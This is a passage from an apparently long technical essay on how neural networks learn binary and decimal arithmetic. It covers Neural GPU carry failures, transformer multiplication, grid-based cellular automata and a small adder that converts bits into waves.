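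It also depended much less on luck. Freivalds and Liepins trained only five networks for multiplication, and all five got nearly 100% of bits right at 200 bits. At 2,000 bits, all five were above 90% and two were above 99%. The results look worse when whole answers are counted instead of bits. The best of the five got 19 of 1,024 products wrong at 2,000 bits, and most of the five made a few mistakes even on short numbers, sometimes on examples from their own training data. The typical network was much better than before, but none of the five matched the best of the earlier 729, which made no errors in its tests.

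### Larger networks and a detour through base 4

Price and colleagues measured the effect of chance more systematically. They trained each version of the original design with about 15 seeds on each of 13 tasks and counted the runs that got fewer than 1% of the longer test answers wrong. With 24 numbers per cell, 41% of runs met this standard, compared with 53% with 128. Doubling to 256 brought no further gain on average.

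Their count also included networks trained without parameter sharing relaxation. In networks with 128 numbers per cell, leaving it out reduced the share of runs that learned their training data from 99% to 77%, but raised the share that generalized from 53% to 62%. Across the 13 tasks, the technique helped networks fit their training examples but did not help them generalize to longer inputs. This is compatible with Kaiser and Sutskever's claim that it was crucial for multiplication, where the obstacle was fitting the training data.

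Size mattered more for harder tasks. The original Neural GPU never learned to multiply decimal numbers. Price and colleagues got it to do so by making it larger and by training it on multiplication in smaller bases first. They summarise how reliably each combination worked:

| Order of bases in training | 128 numbers per cell | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only | fails | fails | struggles |
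| 2, then 10 | fails | struggles | struggles |
| 2, then 5, then 10 | struggles | works | works |
| 2, then 4, then 10 | works | works | works |

Going through base 4 instead of base 5 helped about as much as doubling the network from 128 to 256. The paper doesn't explain why. Base 4 may have helped more because each base-4 digit is a pair of binary digits, so more of what the network learned in base 2 carries over. But one could equally have expected base 5 to help more, because it divides ten.

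Freivalds and Liepins used a different method for decimal multiplication, writing each decimal digit as four bits. Two of their five networks, trained on 5-digit numbers, multiplied 50-digit numbers with less than 1% error. In both cases, decimal multiplication became learnable when the network could start from binary. Price and colleagues also found that lining up the operands in the input helped addition but hurt multiplication.

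### Where the carries stop

All these scores come from tests on random numbers. Price and colleagues took networks that got more than 99% of long random sums entirely right and gave them sums with long carry chains. The binary adders typically failed once a carry had to travel more than about 20 positions.

Adding sums with long carries to the training data helped only up to the length of the training numbers. These had 20 digits, so no carry in training could run further than 20 positions, and the resulting network usually got carries of 20 right but not carries of 30.

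This is strong evidence that the network had not learned exact ripple-carry addition. A ripple-carry adder passes a carry through the 25th column the same way it does through the fifth, and the Neural GPU uses the same weights at every cell. If it had learned this operation exactly, it would not have started failing between 20 and 30 bits. It may have learned a different procedure that works only over a limited distance, or an approximate version of the right one, in which the carry signal weakens as it moves across columns. The test results are consistent with both.

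Zhechev and Walas got better generalization from their grid adders, though over smaller widths. They trained the adders on numbers of up to 3 bits and tested them on every width up to 8, and at least 98% of the output bits were correct. Adders trained on 2-bit numbers got worse with each extra bit. Zhechev and Walas suggest, but did not directly test, that the difference arises because three bits is the smallest width with a middle column, so a network has to learn to pass a carry through a column instead of just into one. But the Neural GPU trained on 20-bit numbers, so it should have generalized too if that were all a network needed. The grid adders were tested only up to 8 bits, so it is unknown whether their carries would also have failed by the 30th column.

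Decimal addition shows most clearly how much depends on the seed. Price and colleagues trained the same decimal adder with 1,121 seeds and recorded how many carries in a row it took before more than half of each adder's answers were wrong. For 94% of the seeds, the limit was between 7 and 9 carries. For another 5.5%, it was at least 33. About 1% reached 52 or more, and the best adder reached 112.

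Hardly any adders fell between 9 and 33. This gap suggests that training arrives at one of two kinds of procedure, and much more often at the worse one, because networks that had learned the same procedure with varying success should show a gradual spread. Even among the successful adders, the number of survivors fell roughly as a power of the carry length. Price and colleagues estimated that finding an adder that could handle 1,000 carries would take 200 million runs. Fitting a power law to the three figures quoted above gives closer to two million, which is still impractical.

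### How often a random sum has a long carry

Networks with such different limits could all score above 99% because random numbers seldom produce long carries. In a random sum, a column generates a carry (both bits 1) with a chance of 1/4 and propagates one (exactly one bit 1) with a chance of 1/2. The chance that a carry starts in a given column and runs for at least k positions, counting the first, is therefore

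1/4 × (1/2)^(k−1) = 1/2^(k+1)

In a sum of two random n-bit numbers there are about n places where it could start, so the expected number of carries that run k positions or more is about n / 2^(k+1). (This is a slight overestimate, because a carry that starts near the top has no room to run that far.)

The table applies this reasoning to 2,000-bit sums. Its last column applies it, with the correction for room, to a training set like Kaiser and Sutskever's, made up of 10,000 random sums at each length from 1 to 20 bits.

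| Length of carry, k | Expected number in one 2,000-bit sum | Random 2,000-bit sums needed to expect one | Expected number in the whole training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 31 | 1 | 21,000 |
| 10 or more | 1 | 1 | 320 |
| 15 or more | 0.03 | 33 | 3 |
| 20 or more | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.005 |
| 30 or more | 0.000001 | 1.1 million | none |
| 40 or more | 0.000000001 | 1.1 billion | none |

The longest carry in a typical sum of two random 2,000-bit numbers runs only about ten positions. An adder that always lost a carry after it had traveled 20 positions would get about one such sum in 2,100 wrong, so it would have a better than even chance of getting a thousand of them all right. An adder that lost carries after 30 positions would probably get a million right. A perfect score on random 2,000-bit sums is therefore good evidence that a network can handle long numbers, but almost no evidence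 that it can handle long carries.

The problem is even harder to detect in decimal addition. Two digits start a carry when they add up to 10 or more, as 45 of the 100 possible pairs do. They pass on an incoming carry only when they add up to exactly 9, as 10 of the pairs do. Each further position a carry travels therefore makes it ten times rarer, compared with twice as rare in binary. An adder that failed at seven carries in a row, like many of the 1,121, would get only about one in 24,000 random 100-digit sums wrong.

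The limits of about 20 positions in binary and 7 to 9 in decimal correspond to similarly rare carries. Price and colleagues estimate that a bit in a random binary number has a chance of about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million, of being part of a carry that travels 20 positions. In decimal, the chance is also one in a million for a carry of six positions. The networks seem to have learned to carry about as far as their training data required. In binary they seem to have gone somewhat further, if their data resembled the set in the table, which would contain about three carries of 15 positions or more and almost certainly none of 20.

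Testing on longer numbers does little to change this, because doubling their length adds only about one position to the longest carry one can expect. In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, Wei (2026) built a learned cellular automaton that adds by updating all its cells until none of them changes, so the number of updates reflects how far the carries had to go. Random sums settled after 16 updates at 10,000 bits and after 22 at a million bits, which means that even a million-bit random test exercises carries of only about 20 positions. Adding one to a number made up entirely of ones took 10,001 updates at the shorter length and 1,000,001 at the longer.

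Wei's automaton got all of these sums right, including the ones with the longest possible carries. But its task was easier than the Neural GPU's, because Wei trained it directly on single steps of the correct local rule rather than on sums and their answers. The automaton also rounds every cell to a definite symbol after each update, which prevents small errors from building up.

Most of the networks from the 729 runs failed on random 2,000-bit numbers. For addition, long carries can't be the main reason, because a typical sum of that size has no carry longer than about ten positions, and the training set had hundreds of carries that long. The networks must have failed at something else that gets harder with length, such as bringing together bits that start 2,001 positions apart or keeping values steady over 8,002 updates. Picking the networks that did well at 2,000 bits selects for these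 abilities but not for handling long carries, so there is no reason to expect the few that succeeded to handle long carries better than the rest.

### Two times two with 99 zeros in front

Neural GPUs had similar weaknesses in multiplication. Price and colleagues tested a decimal network that made errors on fewer than 1% of products of random 100-digit numbers. It failed much more often on pairs of numbers whose product was 10¹⁰⁰ or 10¹⁰⁰ − 1, and on highly symmetric numbers.

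The network also failed on some very easy products. It correctly gave 4 for 2 × 2, but when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it, which changes only the problem's length, it gave a wrong answer with a run of stray digits in the middle. One network got 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits wrong when they were written this way.

The errors followed a pattern. With the zeros in front, the answer to 2 × 1 ended in 07 and the answer to 2 × 4 ended in 28, which would be the right endings if the 2 had been a 7. The network got 3 × 3 and 3 × 5 right with the same number of zeros. The long row of zeros seems to have disturbed how the network recorded certain digits and left its multiplication more or less intact, but Price and colleagues did not look inside the network to check.

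Random testing could hardly have caught this either, because a random 100-digit number has a one in 10⁹⁹ chance of starting with 99 zeros. Short products and long random ones both provided good evidence for the right answer, but the network did not combine them into a rule that covered a short product padded with leading zeros.

Networks with different seeds failed on different products of this kind, so averaging the outputs of several networks removed the problem. Kaiser and Sutskever had likewise found that the average of five networks almost always generalized perfectly on binary tasks. But averaging does not correct mistakes that all the networks share, and Price and colleagues reported that all of them consistently failed when a carry had to run for many steps.

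### Scores on structured tests

A decade after the original paper, *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reported that the Neural GPU works on random numbers up to at least 2,000 bits long, for both addition and multiplication. It works on structured tests only up to at most 20 bits for addition and at most 8 bits for multiplication, and 8 bits is less than half the 20-bit length it trained on.

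These figures give the right general impression but are less precise than they look. The paper's structured test uses repdigits, which produce no long carry chains in binary addition, so a network could pass it at any length and still fail on all ones plus one. The limit of 20 matches the point where Price and colleagues saw long carries fail, so it probably comes from their experiment, which used a different kind of test. The figure of 8 bits for multiplication is harder to trace, because the failures Price and colleagues describe in detail are decimal, and the 2025 paper does not explain where the number comes from.

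Papazov and colleagues repeated both limits in 2026 alongside results for their own networks, some of which learned addition from worked traces and passed the repeated-digit test at 5,000 digits. Their comparison lists the Neural GPU as having 10,368 parameters, a third of the actual number, apparently because it counts only one of the three sets of convolution weights in each unit. Neither Kaiser and Sutskever nor Price and colleagues report testing long carries on the original 2015 networks, the few out of 729 that made no errors at 2,000 bits. One of them might have been a lucky exception like the decimal adder that reached 112, but the published scores aren't enough to tell.

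## Multiplication on a grid: does the difficulty lie in the task or the layout?

The Neural GPU learned binary multiplication from plain examples, but transformers have had much more trouble with multiplication. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, without writing out any working, most language models get over 90% of three-digit decimal products right, but even the strongest fail on five-digit products. Known limits on fixed-depth circuits do not explain this difficulty, because multiplication lies within those limits.

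*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) argues that the middle digits of a product depend on many digits scattered through the input, and that ordinary training does not lead a transformer to combine them. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that the digits are far apart only because we write numbers in a row. On a suitable grid, each step of multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a tiny network can learn it.

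### Combining distant digits

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each symbol in its input and updates these lists layer by layer. Its attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and each earlier one, then brings in a weighted average of the information stored at those positions.

Bai and colleagues trained two small transformers, each with two layers and four heads, to multiply four-digit decimal numbers written with the lowest digit first. They trained one in the ordinary way, on 80,800 problems and their answers. It got about 81% of digits right but only about 1% of whole answers, even on its training data. A network with 12 layers did no better. A much larger model may still do better, since they cite earlier work in which a model with two billion parameters reached 95%.

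The other transformer was first trained on worked examples. For 12 × 34, the text between the question and the answer contained 48 (12 × 4), 360 (12 × 30) and their total, 408. With each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more symbols from the start of these intermediate steps, until only the question and answer remained. The resulting network got all 1,000 test products right without writing out any steps.

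To find out what the two networks did differently, Bai and colleagues looked for a quantity that long multiplication needs in every column:

column total k = the sum of all products aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry from column k − 1

Here a₀ and b₀ are the lowest digits of the two numbers. The last digit of the total goes into the answer, and the rest is the carry. A weighted sum of the successful network's internal numbers gave these totals much more accurately than a weighted sum of the failed network's. The researchers also changed one input digit at a time and measured how the score of each output digit changed. In the failed network, the middle digits of the answer did not respond properly to some of the input digits they depend on.

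The successful network used two stages to collect the products it needed. In the first layer, each head attended to one pair of digits, such as a₁ and b₁, and stored information about the pair at the current position. The heads in the second layer then read from the earlier positions where the right pairs were stored. The hundreds digit, for example, depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, as well as the lower products that determine the carry, and Bai and colleagues traced these to a few earlier positions. The final layer represented the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. The researchers saw no such pattern in the failed network.

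The failed network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest, and later the third-lowest. It never learned the four digits in between, although they were the only remaining source of error. Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum. As with the 1986 adder, though, a stalled loss does not prove that no downhill path existed.

They then repaired the failed network by attaching a simple readout to two of the second-layer heads and adding a loss term that penalised the difference between the readout and the correct column total. The same two-layer design reached 99% without worked examples, learning the outer digits first and then working inwards.

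This shows that the network was large enough and that learning the column totals was the obstacle. It is weaker evidence that distance made the totals hard to learn, because the extra signal gave the network the answer to the hardest part of each column. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy is specific to multiplication.

### A three-bit product on the grid

The grid has one row for each bit of the first number and one column for each bit of the second. Each cell starts with the product of its row's bit and its column's bit, which is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. A cell in row i and column j, counting from zero, has place value 2^(i+j), so cells on the same diagonal, running from upper right to lower left, have the same place value.

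The table shows one way to multiply 111 by 101 (7 × 5) on such a grid. The rows stand for the ones, twos and fours bits of 111, and the three numbers in each entry stand for the ones, twos and fours bits of 101.

| Row | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 0 1 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| Twos | 1 0 1 | 1 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
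| Fours | 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 | 2 1 1 | 0 2 1 | 0 0 2 | 0 0 0 1 |

In each of the first two steps, every number moves one cell down and to the left unless it is already in the left-hand column or the bottom row. Numbers that end up in the same cell are added together. After step 2, the left-hand column and the bottom row contain the column totals before carrying, which are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1.

The carries then travel along the same path, down the left-hand column and right along the bottom row. A cell that contains 2 becomes 0 and carries 1 to the next cell. In this example the carry moves three times and ends up in an extra cell at the end of the bottom row. Reading along the path from the lowest bit gives 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the answer is 100011, or 32 + 2 + 1 = 35.

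Every number in this calculation moves to a cell that touches its old one. To work out a cell's next value, it is enough to know the 3 × 3 block of cells around it, plus whether the cell is on the collecting edge. Longer numbers need a larger grid and more steps, but the block stays the same size. (A web version of Wei's paper describes the carries as moving along the diagonals. Since all the cells on a diagonal have the same place value, a carry actually has to move to the next diagonal.)

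Wei's network learns its own local rule for this type of grid. It calculates a change to each cell's number from the 3 × 3 block around the cell, using 16 hidden units and 321 parameters. The program rounds the result to a whole number, replaces negative numbers with zero, and repeats the update until no cell changes. Wei trained the network on numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It got every test answer right at all lengths up to 4,096 bits, about 683 times the longest training length, and all ten seeds succeeded. Nine of ten seeds succeeded with 161 parameters, and three of ten succeeded with 81.

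The number of steps suggests that these tests used ordinary random numbers. Multiplying two 4,096-bit numbers took 4,106 steps. In the scheme above, bringing the products together takes about as many steps as there are bits in each number, which would leave only about ten steps for carries. If carries move one position at a time, a carry across the full 8,192-bit answer would need about twice as many steps in total. The results therefore show that the rule works on very long numbers, but they are weaker evidence that it can handle very long carries.

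### How much of the algorithm is in the layout?

Part of the multiplication is already done in Wei's grid before the network starts. The grid contains every product of two bits, with products of the same place value on the same diagonal. The network still has to add up the diagonals and carry.

Wei also makes carrying easier. For each cell, the network receives its number, v, and a second number, p = cos(πv), which is 1 when v is even and −1 when v is odd. The two results that carrying requires are then simple weighted sums:

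bit to keep = (1 − p) / 2

carry to pass on = (v − bit to keep) / 2

Given p, a small network mainly has to learn where to send each number. Without it, the network would also have to learn to tell odd numbers from even ones, which gets harder as the column totals grow.

The training may have given the network even more help. Wei calls the method "chaos training", which in an earlier paper on addition meant training the network on single steps of a rule Wei already knew, starting from random states. The web version instead describes training on the digits of the final answer, with noise added along the way. If the network learned from single steps, it copied a multiplication procedure rather than inferring one from products.

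Wei's best reply is that five other architectures all failed on the same grid, which included the extra number p. They were three transformers, a recurrent-style network called Mamba, and a network that processes each cell separately. If the layout contained most of the algorithm, at least some of them should have succeeded.

This comparison is weaker than it sounds. The network that processes each cell separately could not have succeeded, because it cannot move information between cells. One transformer received no position information, so it could not tell which cells were neighbours. The other two transformers and Mamba read the grid as a single row of cells, although those two transformers did receive each cell's position. The web version, which describes the numbers as decimal, also mentions a transformer on the grid that worked at up to about ten times its training length. The comparison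 does support the narrower claim that a good layout is not enough without a network that uses it.

Defenders of the long-distance explanation can point out that the top bit of a product depends on every bit of both numbers, whatever the layout. The grid replaces one long-distance connection with thousands of short steps. Wei accepts this, but describes the dependency as long in time rather than in distance. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot keep replacing distance with more steps as the numbers get longer, unless it writes out intermediate steps.

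If a task counts as local whenever some layout makes each of its steps local, then every task a computer can do also counts as local. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do all of these tasks by reading and writing one cell at a time and moving only to neighbouring cells. Wei says that some tasks really are long-range, so the definition needs a stricter limit on what the layout may contain or how many steps the calculation may take. Wei does note two practical limits. The grid needs space that grows with the square of the numbers' length, and we know how to lay out multiplication only because we already know how to multiply.

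The Neural GPU suggests that the square grid is not essential. It received its two numbers in a single row and, as Papazov and colleagues note, trained only on inputs, answers and an upper bound on the number of steps. Its best version still multiplied random 2,000-bit numbers correctly, although networks of that design failed on structured products. Like Wei's network, the Neural GPU applies the same local rule everywhere and takes more steps for longer inputs. These shared features may matter more for long numbers than the exact layout of the input.

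### Small changes in layout

More direct evidence comes from experiments that change the layout but not the network. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained transformers on the same task as Bai and colleagues, four-digit decimal multiplication without written steps. When they put a space between neighbouring digits, three networks got 78%, 80% and 89% of products right. Without spaces, the one network they trained got 1%.

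The spaces roughly doubled the distance between digits, so distance in the written sequence cannot be the main obstacle. Satariyan and colleagues suggest a different one. A transformer predicts each symbol from the position just before it, so without spaces, that position has to both represent one digit of the answer and compute the next. A space has no value to represent, so its position is free for the calculation. They did not test this explanation, and the spaces may also have helped by giving the network more positions in which to compute.

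They did find the carry at these positions. They took the internal numbers at the space before the thousands digit and replaced them with those from another product that had nearly always the same column sum but a different incoming carry. In the best network, this changed the digit to match the new carry in 84% of cases. (The same experiment could also work if the space stored the column sum and carry already added together.)

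The middle digits were again the last to be learned, and most of the remaining errors there were off by one. This supports Bai and colleagues' view that the hardest digits are those that combine the most products. But the network learned most of them with only a change in layout and no hints about column totals. The two studies are not a perfect match, because this network also trained on different data, a million examples chosen to include plenty of carries.

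Layout can matter just as much in addition. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two decimal numbers from 0 to 99. The networks got 92% of these sums right. When Shintani added an extra zero in front of each number, so that 49+07 became 049+007, they got 0.08% right. Training on both layouts raised this to 44% but reduced accuracy on the original layout to 59%. The networks seem to have tied what they learned about digits to particular positions in the text.

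The best layout depends on the operation. Price and colleagues gave small Neural GPUs sums written in three ways: unpadded (12345+67), padded with zeros (12345+00067), and aligned with one number above the other. Aligned numbers were the easiest to add, and unpadded numbers were the hardest. But alignment made multiplication harder.

Price and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but it may arise because the two tasks combine different pairs of digits. Addition combines each digit with one digit of the other number, and alignment puts the two side by side. Multiplication combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other. If the numbers start end to end, one can slide across the other, and every pair meets along the way. Aligned numbers start halfway through that slide. Whatever the reason, a layout can help with one operation and hinder another, even when both use the same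 digits and the same kind of network.

### An adder with 99 parameters

Wei's earlier adder used the same approach with 99 parameters and handled carries a million positions long. It trained on 16-bit numbers in about 24 seconds. It took a long time to add one to a number whose bits were all ones and a short time to add random numbers, as expected of a ripple-carry adder in which separate carries can travel at the same time.

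Such an adder might work at any length because each cell contains one of a fixed list of symbols and is influenced only by nearby cells, which limits the number of possible local situations. If the network gives the right next symbol in all of them, its steps are exact for any number of cells. One could check every situation and then prove that the rule adds correctly. The multiplication network has no such fixed list, because the numbers in its cells can grow as the operands get longer.

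This success does not show that the network can learn addition from inputs and answers alone. Wei acknowledges that the fast training depended on knowing the correct next state of every cell. Without those states, training would probably require working backwards through the entire calculation, which takes much more computation.

### Adders trained only on their answers

Zhechev and Walas trained their grid adders on this harder task. Their system, NCPU (Neural Cellular Processing Unit), receives no information about carries or intermediate steps during training. Each bit is a disc of cells on a grid, with every cell in the disc set to +1 or −1. The input discs are on the left and the output discs are on the right. Each cell responds to the 7 × 7 block around it, and on average a random half of the cells update at each step. The loss compares only the output discs with the correct answer.

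The layout again made a large difference. With the two 4-bit numbers in neighbouring columns, training took about 3,800 steps on average, compared with about 10,000 when both were in a single column. For 8-bit numbers, training took about 5,100 steps with two columns, while none of ten seeds succeeded within 20,000 steps with a single column. The two-column layout places the bits that must be added near each other, much as alignment did for the Neural GPU.

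Zhechev and Walas tested 13 of their 4-bit adders on all 256 possible sums. Eleven made no mistakes, and the other two each got one sum wrong. The 8-bit adders had also failed on only a few sums.

These adders nevertheless seem to use a recognisable carry procedure. In the sum 127 + 1, the output bits settled in order from lowest to highest. Output bits that received no carry settled after 6 to 9 steps, and those at the end of an eight-bit carry chain after 33 to 35. Zhechev and Walas also set one of the 16 numbers in every cell to zero throughout the calculation. One 8-bit adder then got 90% of sums without carries right, but only 18% of those with carry chains of three or more bits. For another, the figures were 90% and 0%. Only ten of the test sums had no carry, so the 90% figures are rough, but the difference is large enough to show that this number was important for carrying.

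The NCPU adders are hard to reconcile with Wei's claim that any accuracy below 100% proves a network has not learned the rule at all. They pass carries from bit to bit much as a ripple-carry adder does, yet they get about one sum in 10,000 wrong. A network can apparently learn the main steps of an algorithm but execute them imperfectly.

A more serious weakness is that the answers decay in longer runs. From step 64 to step 128, the range used in training, they were nearly as reliable throughout as at the end. By step 256, only 2% to 69% of answers were still correct in the three worst of the four adders tested, while the best still had half of its answers right at step 1,024.

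The likely reason is that the loss rewarded correct outputs only up to step 128, so the network learned to keep the answer steady for that long. It can do this without reaching a fixed point, a state that the rule leaves unchanged. If each update shifts the cells' numbers slightly, the answer can stay correct for 100 steps and have a flipped bit after 200. Wei's adder avoids this by rounding its cells and stopping only at a fixed point. Zhechev and Walas propose training the network to hold its answers longer as a next step.

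The adders' ability to handle longer numbers also depended on their training data. They could add 8-bit numbers with few wrong bits after training on 3-bit numbers, but not after training on 2-bit numbers.

In a 2-bit sum, a carry from the ones column can pass through the twos column, but it then becomes the top bit of the answer and never enters another column with two input bits. In a 3-bit sum such as 011 + 001, the carry passes from the ones column through the twos column and into the fours column. A longer carry chain only repeats this step. Zhechev and Walas suggest that this is why three bits were enough, but larger training numbers also differ in other ways. A more direct test would be to train on 3-bit sums but leave out the 8 of the 64 possible pairs in which a carry from the ones column passes through the twos column. If their explanation is right, a network trained on the other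 56 should have trouble with longer numbers even though it has seen all three columns in use.

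## An 8-bit adder that converts bits to an analog value

The grid adders pass a carry from each bit to the next. *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* (Casey Primozic, 2023) describes a small network that does most of its adding without carries. The network turns the bits into a single quantity, much as an audio player turns digital sound into a voltage, and then recovers the bits of the answer from its size.

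The network receives two numbers from 0 to 255 as 16 inputs, with −1 standing for a 0 bit and +1 for a 1 bit. It has eight outputs, one for each bit of the answer, so the answer omits any carry out of the highest bit. For example, 75 + 214 should give 289 − 256 = 33.

Primozic expected the units to act as logic gates that pass carries along, and thought the network might need at least eight layers to get a carry through a sum like 11111111 + 00000001. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* contains a design of that kind. Each layer replaces one number with the XOR of the two numbers' bits and the other with the AND of their bits, shifted one place to the left. This leaves their total unchanged, apart from any carry out of the top bit. Nothing is left to carry after as many layers as there are bits, so 8-bit numbers take eight layers, each 16 units wide. Primozic's network added 8-bit numbers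 with three layers, the widest of which had 12 units.

### How Primozic found the procedure

The first network had five layers. Primozic trained it on random sums, and it reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in almost every run, but it had too many weights to interpret. Primozic therefore removed layers and units and retrained it. The smallest network that still learned to add had layers of 12, 10 and 8 units, with 422 parameters (204 + 130 + 88). Networks of this size reached perfect solutions less often, and whether they did depended on their starting weights.

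Even 422 numbers showed no obvious pattern, except that many were close to simple values such as 0, 1, 0.5 and −0.25. Primozic began periodically rounding these to the simple values during training, so that the other weights could adjust. After several repetitions the network was perfect again, and the first layer's weights had a clear pattern: in many units they doubled from one bit to the next, and they usually matched across the two input numbers. Primozic then plotted the outputs of several units against the sum of the inputs, and the plots looked like waves.

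The rounding made these weights tidier than ordinary training would have left them. But in a longer account, *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks*, Primozic reports that similar patterns appeared in the first layer every time, so the rounding probably did not create them. It is less clear that the larger networks worked the same way, because they could have learned other procedures and Primozic analyzed only the small one.

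### From bits to a wave

Suppose a unit gives the eight bits of each number the weights w, 2w, 4w and so on up to 128w, starting from the lowest bit. With inputs of −1 and +1, its weighted sum is

total = 2w × (a + b − 255) + bias

The total depends only on a + b, so 75 + 214 and 200 + 89 give the same result. The addition is finished before the activation function is applied. A digital-to-analog converter works similarly, with resistors whose values double from bit to bit. The 1986 symmetry detector also had doubling weights, but it used them to compare the two halves of a string.

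The network still has to turn a + b back into bits. If we number the bits from zero, starting with the lowest, bit j is 0 for 2ʲ consecutive values of a + b, 1 for the next 2ʲ, and then repeats. It is therefore a square wave with a period of 2ʲ⁺¹, and it equals 1 when the remainder of a + b after division by the period is at least half the period.

| Bit | Period | Remainder of 289 | Half the period | Value of the bit |
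|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 64 | 33 | 32 | 1 |
| 7 | 256 | 33 | 128 | 0 |

The other five bits are 0, so the answer is 00100001, or 33. Long carry chains make no difference to this method. For example, 255 + 1 is 256, which leaves a remainder of 0 for every period, so all eight bits are 0.

A sine wave can stand in for the square wave, because only its sign matters:

sin(π × (a + b + ½) / 2ʲ) is positive when bit j is 0 and negative when it is 1

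The ½ makes the wave cross zero between whole numbers instead of at a whole number. In Primozic's network, the bias produces this shift. It is usually about as large as the unit's smallest weight, which is half the change in the total when a + b increases by 1.

### One unit in detail

The first layer used an activation function that Primozic had designed earlier and named Ameo. In its basic form, it is −1 for inputs up to −3, rises to +1 at −1, falls to −1 at 1, then rises to +1 at 3 and stays there for larger inputs. Its graph looks like a short piece of a wave and crosses zero at −2, 0 and 2. The other two layers used tanh.

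One of the 12 units has weights of about 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 on the lowest four bits of both numbers. Its weights on bit 4 are −1 for the first number and +1 for the second, and the top three bits have a weight of 0. The bias is about −1/16. If L is the sum of the numbers formed by the lowest four bits, and a₄ and b₄ are the next bits up, then

total = L/8 − 31/16 + 2 × (b₄ − a₄)

L runs from 0 to 30, and the lowest four bits produce a carry when L is at least 16. The table shows what the unit does in each case.

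| a₄ and b₄ | L | Total | Unit's output | Correct bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 0 to 15 | −1.94 to −0.06 | positive | 0 |
| equal | 16 to 30 | 0.06 to 1.81 | negative | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 to 15 | 0.06 to 1.94 | negative | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 16 to 30 | 2.06 to 3.81 | positive | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 to 15 | −3.94 to −2.06 | negative | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 16 to 30 | −1.94 to −0.19 | positive | 0 |

The sign of the output therefore gives bit 4 of the answer for every input, and a positive output means 0. For 75 + 214, the lowest four bits form 11 and 6, so L is 17, and bit 4 is 0 in the first number and 1 in the second. The total is 2.19 and the output is positive, which matches the 0 in bit 4 of the answer, 33.

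This also explains why an activation function with only three zero crossings is enough. Bits 5 to 7 of the inputs can't affect bit 4 of the answer, so the unit can ignore them. The five lowest bits of each input represent a number from 0 to 31, so their sum is at most 62. Over that range, bit 4 changes only three times, at 16, 32 and 48. The other bits follow the same pattern at different scales, so the wave never needs more than two periods.

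Because the signs on bit 4 are opposite, the total is not strictly a function of the sum. Compared with equal signs, opposite signs shift the wave by half a period, which only swaps its positive and negative values.

Three other units give bits 0, 3 and 5 of the answer in much the same way. For bit 0, the wave amounts to an XOR gate. The unit's weights on the two lowest input bits are about 1 and −1, its bias is about 1, and its output is positive when exactly one of the two bits is 1. Primozic had designed the function to compute XOR in a single unit.

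### The later layers and the top bit

According to Primozic, the second and third layers mainly send the waves to the right outputs, combine them and sharpen them. In the example above, the basic version of Ameo turns the total of 2.19 into about 0.19, but the target for a 0 bit is −1. If a later unit multiplied 0.19 by −10, tanh would turn the result into about −0.95. Guitar distortion pedals flatten a smooth wave into a squarer one in the same way.

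Some bits needed a combination of several units. Primozic reports that the network added waves with different periods to produce a shifted wave that no single unit supplied. The post's example doesn't show this very well. It compares −sin(x/2) + sin(x/4) − sin(x/6) with sin(x/2 + π), which equals −sin(x/2), so the first of the three waves alone would have been enough.

The weights for the top bit are better evidence that the network combined units, and they suggest that it did not entirely avoid using carries. Only three of the 12 units receive bit 7 of the inputs. One has weights that do not double steadily, and its sign does not give the right answer. The other two have weights of roughly 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 on bits 4 to 7, but 0 on the lowest three bits. When each of positions 4, 5 and 6 has a 1 in exactly one of the two numbers, the contributions from those positions cancel almost exactly.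 Those positions then pass along any carry from below, so bit 7 of the sum depends on whether a carry arrives, and these two units receive little or no information about that.

Three other units respond almost entirely to the lowest three bits. Their waves have different periods, but each crosses zero between a sum of 7 and a sum of 8, where the lowest three bits begin to produce a carry. Adding these waves could give the later layers a usable carry signal, but this is a guess, because Primozic printed only the first layer's weights. If it is right, single units handle several of the bits without a carry, while the top bit relies on something like a carry from a block of lower bits.

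### How much the activation function supplied

Primozic could not get a network of this size to learn addition with tanh in every layer, and wrote that using Ameo "almost felt like cheating". That concern is reasonable because the wave shape that takes the place of the carry was built into Ameo before training. Training still had to find weights that double from each bit to the next and are the same for both numbers.

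The exact shape of the activation function mattered little. When Primozic replaced Ameo with a sine, training led to much the same solution, with weights that were fractions of π instead of fractions of 1. This is expected, since a sine crosses zero every π and Ameo crosses zero every 2. The method therefore does not depend on some peculiarity of Ameo, though it may still depend on the function being a wave, because a sine is also a wave.

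In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) measured how much a wave-shaped function helps networks with a related task, adding several numbers and giving the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Dropping the overflow from 8-bit addition is the same operation with p = 256. However, their networks do not have to learn place values, because they receive a count of how often each value occurs instead of bits. Huang and Li proved that two sine units with biases are enough for any number of terms. With ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero, the number of units must grow in proportion to the number of terms.

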